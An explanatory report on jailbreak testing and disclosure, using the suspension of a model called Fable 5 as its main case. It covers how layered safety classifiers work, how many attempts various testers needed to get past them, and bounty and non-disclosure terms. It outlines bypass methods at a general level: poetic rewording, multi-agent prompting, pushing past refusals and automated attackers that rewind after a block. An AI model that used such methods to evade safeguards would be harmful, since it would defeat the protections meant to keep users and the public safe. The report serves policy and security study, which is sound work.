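# Public jailbreak testing of AI models: how findings should be disclosed and who is responsible for what they reveal

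## What a jailbreak is and who tests for one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. These safeguards, also called guardrails, limit what the model will do for a user. A typical one stops a chatbot from writing malware or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers pay people to attack their guardrails so they can fix weaknesses before hostile users find them, which security specialists call red-teaming. Many other people attack guardrails uninvited, and some publish the results.

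The consequences of jailbreaks have become more serious. When VentureBeat (2024) described a new jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its examples of the output were explicit song lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. Two years later, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic, a bypass that Amazon researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model within days of releasing it. Anthropic has described Fable 5's safeguards in some detail, so the model is a good worked example, though the company is describing its own product.

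### How a guarded model works

Developers build some of the protection into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this training among the most common safeguards, along with systems outside the model that catch harmful output before the user sees it.

Many of those outer systems are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they rate as dangerous. Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained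 the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself.

The company also ran Fable 5 through ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. The delay may occur because a single request can look innocent, while a series of requests gives the classifier more evidence. 10a Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, found roughly the same thing.

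When Fable 5 blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system sends certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, along with apparent attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involve no such handover and that it informs users whenever one happens. But even professional outside testers could not readily tell which model was answering, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tester may therefore mistake an answer that Anthropic intended Opus 4.8 to give for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5.

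In addition to using classifiers, Anthropic monitors traffic after the fact. It keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to look for attacks that operate across many requests. It also allows only vetted partners to use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both are restricted models, meaning that the developer withholds their most dangerous capabilities from general users, through guardrails on Fable 5 and by limiting who can use Mythos 5.

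### The safety margin and the grades of jailbreak

A classifier can make two kinds of error: letting a dangerous request through or blocking a harmless one. Anthropic chooses to block more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls the probably harmless requests it blocks the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge in cybersecurity because many of its skills serve both attackers and defenders. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four classes. Ransomware and other work that mostly helps attackers is prohibited use. Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find are high-risk dual use. Finding vulnerabilities that those models can find is low-risk dual use, and debugging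 and patching are benign. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk classes, but they also block a large fraction of the low-risk class and occasionally something benign. So a programmer who asks Fable 5 to look for an ordinary flaw in her own code may be blocked. If she rewords the request until Fable 5 complies, she has jailbroken it to get help that Opus 4.8 might well have given her anyway.

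Anthropic would grade that as a minor jailbreak: it gets into the safety margin, or a little way into ambiguous territory, without reaching the core behaviour that the classifiers are there to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak does reach that core, but unlocks only some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them with one technique, and it worries developers most because an attacker need not find a new way in for every step of an attack. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since drafted a finer scoring scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.)

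At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of its own product, Fable 5, reported by then to be minor, based on criteria it had set itself.

Definitions of "universal" also differ. Anthropic's launch post defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user deal with the model as if the safeguards were not there. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, counts any attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The difference affects how to classify what UK AISI found in Fable 5. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it so that it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps, but they could not reliably complete a long attack. Anthropic called this progress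 towards a universal jailbreak. Under a definition that counts answers to single questions, it might already have been one. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing which definition is meant.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

An engineer can usually find the faulty code behind an ordinary software bug, show which input triggers it, and ship a patch that removes it. A jailbreak doesn't stem from a faulty line of code that an engineer could find in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the difference to the fact that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes AI models. This often makes their weaknesses harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

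Attackers search for wording that gets a model to ignore its safety controls. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that researchers in Italy did this to 31 AI systems by putting requests into poetic language. The same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The jailbreaker who posts as Pliny told VentureBeat that people sometimes reported that one of Pliny's prompts had stopped working, but that it would work again after a few retries or a couple of changed words.

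The Italian result also shows that a single approach can work on many companies' products at once, which rarely happens with a bug in one company's code. But a jailbreak does not always transfer easily. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, needed five days to adapt one from an earlier version of Fable's safeguards to the launch version.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a developer can usually fix a jailbreak that uses one known technique. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. Jailbreaks are harder to fix in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

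Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. The proof does not show how to find that prompt. Vassilev aims to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend, rather than to achieve a perfect defence.

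The time and money needed to find a jailbreak vary enormously. UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, which took an expert 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models in July 2026. It estimated that $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI rightly warns that these results do not prove that either model is safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

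Developers don't promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them, and expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In its first trends report, UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The public therefore learns very little from hearing that someone has jailbroken a model, unless it also learns what the model produced and how much work the jailbreak took.

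### Who does the testing

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them see, and in-house teams see the most. Anthropic's in-house team built an attacking agent from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The agent had up to 400 turns per attempt and could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards. In-house testers can get the problems they find fixed before anyone outside hears of them, but they work for a company that wants to launch the model.

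Contracted firms test with the materials and access the developer gives them. For Fable 5, Anthropic provided a set of example tasks and, mostly, a variant of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs found a way to make it exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. Such firms are paid and build a track record, and in this case the public learned their results through Anthropic's summary.

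Government institutes have more leverage. UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards at its own discretion, and also tested early versions of Mythos 5 for cyber capability. The system card presents UK AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the June changes. This testing gives governments evidence for policy that does not rely only on a company's claims, although the company still provides the early access.

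Some testers are bounty hunters, who compete for rewards. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs a contest for Anthropic to break the safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June, the public half of the contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts, of which two succeeded, each on a single task. Contestants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind after a block, so the result is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a well-equipped attacker than the number of attempts suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement for their bounties on biological and similar weapons risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses, but cautioned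 that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

Academics and non-profits without a special agreement can test only what any customer can buy. They gain publications and, if they test several developers' models, a comparison that no developer could credibly make itself. But the categories of tester overlap. Matt Fredrikson is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Gray Swan. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which publicly ranks developers' safeguards and privately tests unreleased models for many developers.

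Companies that do business with a developer also test its models for jailbreaks. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and builds models of its own, so it has reasons to look for weaknesses both as a reseller and as a competitor. Those interests justify checking its findings carefully, but they don't make the findings false.

Other testers work independently and publish on social media. They see little beyond the public product, so they often can't tell which layer failed. One of them, Pliny, posted a working jailbreak of GPT-4o about four hours after its debut in May 2024, and claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to SecurityWeek. In 2024, Pliny's stated motives were an intense dislike of being told no and a wish to show the public what models can really do, though Pliny also did some paid red-teaming. No employer or client can stop an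 independent tester from posting, which is why arguments about disclosure so often focus on people like Pliny.

### Three separate questions

Those arguments tend to conflate three questions: whether it was permissible to test the model, whether it was permissible to publish the result in that form and at that time, and who is responsible if somebody later uses what the test revealed to do harm.

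Whether a tester had permission and whether they handled the finding responsibly are separate questions. A contracted tester may have full permission to attack a model and still do wrong by immediately posting the working prompt. An amateur may break a developer's usage policy, which generally forbids probing for harmful output, but then handle the finding responsibly by telling only the developer. Neither answer alone settles who is to blame for later harm, since the attacker may have found the same prompt independently, or the developer may have failed to act on a report for months.

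While discussing deepfakes with VentureBeat, Pliny asked whether the prompter, the model-maker or the model itself is responsible for the output. These options don't include the person who found the prompt and shared it publicly.

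## The Fable 5 case: who found what, whom they told and what followed

Three outside parties said they had got past Fable 5's safeguards in the week of its release. Pliny posted about it on X. Researchers at Amazon told Anthropic, according to the fullest account, and Amazon's chief executive then told the US government, which acted on the report. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model and published a count of those that worked. The main dates are well established, but the parties disagree about what they told one another, and much of the detail comes from unnamed people close to Anthropic, Amazon or the administration.

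### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In April 2026, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model, a tier above its Opus models, but only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers find them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, then added about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Axios pointed out that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic says that in the final month it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. On Tuesday 9 June,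 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), supported the decision with several test results. An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning a cyberattack, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

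The partner's result of zero is probably consistent with UK AISI's success in getting answers to single questions. The partner tried techniques already in circulation, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while UK AISI's red-teamers had time to develop an attack on these particular safeguards. The announcement therefore gave fairly good evidence that known attacks would fail, but much less evidence about what a skilled attacker could do in a few days.

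Three days later Anthropic said that testers had spent "thousands of hours" on Fable 5's safeguards. That figure combines work by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, so it isn't the length of the bounty. Neither number rules out narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. It said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

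### Pliny's public claim

Pliny announced a bypass on X less than 48 hours after Fable 5's launch, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described a method using several AI agents together and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation begins.

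Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all large language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic examined the posted examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage more widely and said it found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

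This dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. The word ordinarily covers talking a model out of its trained refusals, but Anthropic's spokesperson reserved it for something that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with, for example, a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

The factual part is harder for outsiders to settle. Some of the text could well have come from another model, either one of Pliny's other agents or the Opus 4.8 fallback. Anthropic can check this in its logs, but outsiders have only Pliny's screenshots and the company's description of what it found. The system prompt matters least here because Anthropic said in July that getting Claude to reveal one is not a cybersecurity risk and that it publishes these prompts itself.

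Infobae, citing a *Time* report, says that Pliny began sharing techniques openly after several companies ignored Pliny's private warnings. Pliny has worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards and now runs an online community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together. A post from Pliny therefore reaches many capable people quickly, whether or not its claim is correct.

### Amazon's private report

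Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable 5 that week. According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, they found a way to prompt it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce a proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, mentioned a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities but no exploit code. Anthropic argued from the start that other public models could find the same flaws, but the technology news site TNW (2026) could not independently verify this.

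Accounts differ on whom Amazon told first. Herrera and Nolan report that it promptly notified Anthropic. Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the researchers took the finding to the Commerce Department instead of going to Anthropic first. The order matters because telling the developer first is the basic step in coordinated disclosure. Herrera and Nolan's version is somewhat better supported, since they spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, while Newswav relays another outlet's reporting. But they don't give the day or hour of the notice, so Anthropic may have had the report for a couple of days before officials heard of it, or for almost no time.

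Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, already had a call with White House officials scheduled for Thursday 11 June on an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the finding on that call and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy described the jailbreak to him the same day, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

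In this account, the warning was almost accidental. An unnamed person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a different account, saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Amazon said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

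At least five companies besides Amazon called senior members of the administration on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Axios does not name them or describe what they reported, so it is unclear how much their calls added. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not determine what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

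Amazon's motives are still unknown. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, but it also builds competing models. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking the company had "snitched". It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad.

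### The shutdown on 12 June

Officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and held a meeting on Friday before they contacted Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Here’s why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5*, which summarises press reports. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called the meeting. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

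A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without further details. Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues also report the deadline and the scant explanation in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, citing two people familiar with the discussions.

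The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's clock. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the arrival of the letter, while Axios counts them from the 1 p.m. call. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls, so the call is the more likely starting point. On either count, Anthropic missed the deadline by hours. If the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., they ended at 2:30, and the government waited almost three more hours before sending the letter. It is therefore accurate to say that the government demanded compliance within 90 minutes, but the day's events took longer than that suggests.

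Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it (a "deemed export"), so the restriction covered foreign users living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not directly order Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models. Its other models stayed available.

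According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Senior officials likewise told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with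 them. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic says it had little chance to do either. It said in its statement that evening that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no specifics. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not indicated before the ultimatum that it saw the release as a national security threat. Anthropic's representatives did argue to officials that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same and that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

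The two accounts conflict most directly over Friday morning. The official who spoke to Axios described hours of talks, while Anthropic's sources said the warning came without notice. They could both be roughly true if officials spent the morning discussing the bypass and first called it a national security threat at 1 p.m., but this is a guess, and neither side has an obvious reason to correct its account.

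Both sides agree that officials asked for the model to come down, that Amodei answered that the bypass was narrow, and that Anthropic left Fable 5 running until the order came. Anthropic therefore seems to have declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. The evidence that it refused to fix the jailbreak is weaker, since it trained a new classifier to do so over the following weeks. It could hardly have trained and tested one in an afternoon, so its practical choice on Friday was to pause access or leave a disputed weakness in place. Pausing Fable 5 for a few days to check the report would have lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill and conceded that a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, which it openly disputed. If the government's source is right, a pause would also have prevented the order.

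### How Pliny got the blame

Some commentators attributed the shutdown to Pliny. On 16 June, two days after Nolan reported on Amazon's role, 0DIN's website published *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). Hall called Pliny's viral jailbreak the "proximate cause" and wrote that one researcher's bypass had helped take a flagship model away from every customer worldwide.

The mistake is understandable because Pliny's posts were public, the shutdown followed within days, and Anthropic referred to a bypass in its first statement without saying who had found it. According to Newswav, early speculation blamed OpenAI, which was also wrong.

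The evidence points strongly to the Amazon researchers' report as the trigger for the directive. According to Anthropic's later account and the press reports based on sources in the administration and at Amazon, the directive came after the government learned of that report. Sacks's description of a trusted partner of both sides fits Amazon and could hardly fit an anonymous jailbreaker. The content matches too, since Anthropic described the technique behind the order as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, whereas Pliny's claims ranged over explosives and psychological manipulation. Officials may have seen Pliny's posts, and one of the other companies may have mentioned them, but none of these accounts indicates that they influenced the decision.

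The finding that led to the shutdown was shared in private calls and a confidential report, and the public learned of it only afterwards. Pliny did not cause the shutdown, so the case does not show what happens when a tester publishes without waiting.

Hall's post also shows that many jailbreaks can be found without attracting public attention. 0DIN says that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, and that the suspension cut its testing short. Hall does not say what the 11 made the model produce, and 0DIN sells jailbreak-scanning tools, so it has a commercial reason to remind readers that there are more jailbreaks to find.

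### Friction before the launch

Amazon's report reached an administration that already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's directive could not be enforced and found that the measures appeared designed to punish the company.

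A second dispute was over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The company that some outlets named has denied having ties to China. The longer list still damaged trust. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

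Accounts also differ on whether the government objected to the launch date. Newswav says the administration asked Anthropic to delay the launch and Anthropic refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the 9 June date several times and that the government did not object. The Decoder says Anthropic publicly welcomed a recent executive order calling for security reviews of new models but released Fable 5 before the review process existed.

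If the report about the National Security Agency is right, Amazon's finding gave officials who already wanted controls a concrete reason to impose them, which would help explain why a bypass Anthropic considered minor had such large consequences. That wouldn't prove the security concern was a pretext, because the quarrel over Mythos access was itself partly about security, and Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had passed the capability level that Mythos set. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

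### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that their talks with officials ended on Tuesday without agreement. According to press accounts they cite, the officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic had said at launch it probably could not build. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

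Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic knew who those users were. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days before the shutdown and was then offline for more than two weeks.

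Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that behaviour over 99% of the time, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms on routine coding. Anthropic promised to reduce these but did not say how much more often they occur, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the block rate.

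The block rate is also weak evidence of how much safer the public became. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration exploit. If that is right, some users who trigger the new classifier will get the answer from a weaker model. The classifier did fix the specific weakness the government had objected to, and that may be why the order was lifted. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the centre did rate the original safeguards so highly, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model, but this is Anthropic's paraphrase of the centre's opinion.

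Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It announced a team to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began drafting a shared scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, including the company whose report set off the crisis.

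Anthropic has since relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms and released two successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the newer one. No later disclosure appears to have settled whether Amazon told Anthropic first or what officials said to Amodei on the morning of 12 June. Arrangements for outside testing have kept changing. In September, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had been able to test Mythos 5 even while access was limited to selected US organisations.

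## Getting permission to test: terms of service, bounty programmes and the law

A researcher who wants to jailbreak a commercial model can apply to one of the developer's testing programmes or buy an ordinary account. A programme gives her permission and sometimes money, but she usually has to promise not to publish what she finds. With an ordinary account she makes no such promise, but she will probably break the developer's usage policy, and the developer can then close her account.

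### What the developers' programmes offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both run jailbreak bounties separately from their bounties for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and the private programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July cover biology. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through the HackerOne programme it opened after Fable 5's return.

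| | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Universal jailbreaks of its latest safeguards | Potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 |
| Who can take part | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Security researchers | Applicants OpenAI accepts |
| Top payment | $35,000 | No figure in the announcement | $50,000 |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | No terms in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement |
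| Right to publish | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No terms in the announcement | The agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all findings |

Both biology bounties use a fixed set of dangerous questions, and a jailbreak has to work across the set. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the same classifiers. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, and it alone decides which results qualify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required testers to find one prompt that got answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for this in April and doubled the reward in July. It pays for partial successes at its discretion.

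Testers with other kinds of jailbreak have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks. The programme covers flaws such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them. Many jailbreaks would probably fail the second condition because there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for ordinary security flaws and asks people to report them by email instead.

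Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, sees Anthropic's cyber programme as a big change in how seriously the industry takes jailbreaks. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), he cites ChatGPT's bounty as an example of the older attitude. He is right about the public bounty, but OpenAI was already paying for biology jailbreaks in private.

A researcher may not need a jailbreak if the developer will switch off some of the model's blocks. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026 and merged with Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the programme now has three tiers. Defense Access allows work such as malware analysis, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify.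 Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, but is currently open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber challenges, five times each. Without any special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An individual researcher can therefore get permission for some defensive work, but she can't use this programme to measure what the model would do for an attacker. Membership also covers what people do with Claude and doesn't authorise attacks on Claude's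 own guardrails.

### What testers give up

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express permission to discuss any jailbreak, the test questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants, even after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

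Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A working universal jailbreak for biology, published with the questions it answers, could help somebody make a weapon. Keeping the prompt secret after a fix is also defensible, because an attacker might adapt it to another company's model. But these risks don't justify withholding the fact that somebody won the bounty, or how many hours the winner needed. Outsiders could use that information to judge the safeguards, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

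Anthropic has allowed this kind of information to be released before. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in an earlier contest and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. These details don't explain how to repeat the attacks. Under the current agreement, though, participants depend on Anthropic to release such results and can't publicly correct a summary they think is misleading.

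A non-disclosure agreement may also hinder a tester's work after she leaves the programme. If she then finds a jailbreak as an ordinary customer that is similar to one from the programme, she could have trouble proving that she didn't rely on confidential material, so she may decide not to publish.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique would get the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential would get zero. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that testers can raise the official severity of their own discoveries by publishing them, and that a serious weakness can score lower while it is kept secret.

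The terms for ordinary security flaws are more generous. In its security policy of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. They must still wait for the company's written confirmation before telling anyone else. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the written confirmation, so it controls how long the embargo lasts.

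### Testing without an invitation

Most independent testers are customers who accepted the developer's terms of service, including its usage policy, when they opened an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain that these policies generally prohibit prompts meant to draw out undesirable outputs, including many that are legal. A company can enforce the policy by closing the account or going to court. The rules are meant to deter misuse, but they apply equally to someone who asks for malware to find out whether the model will write it.

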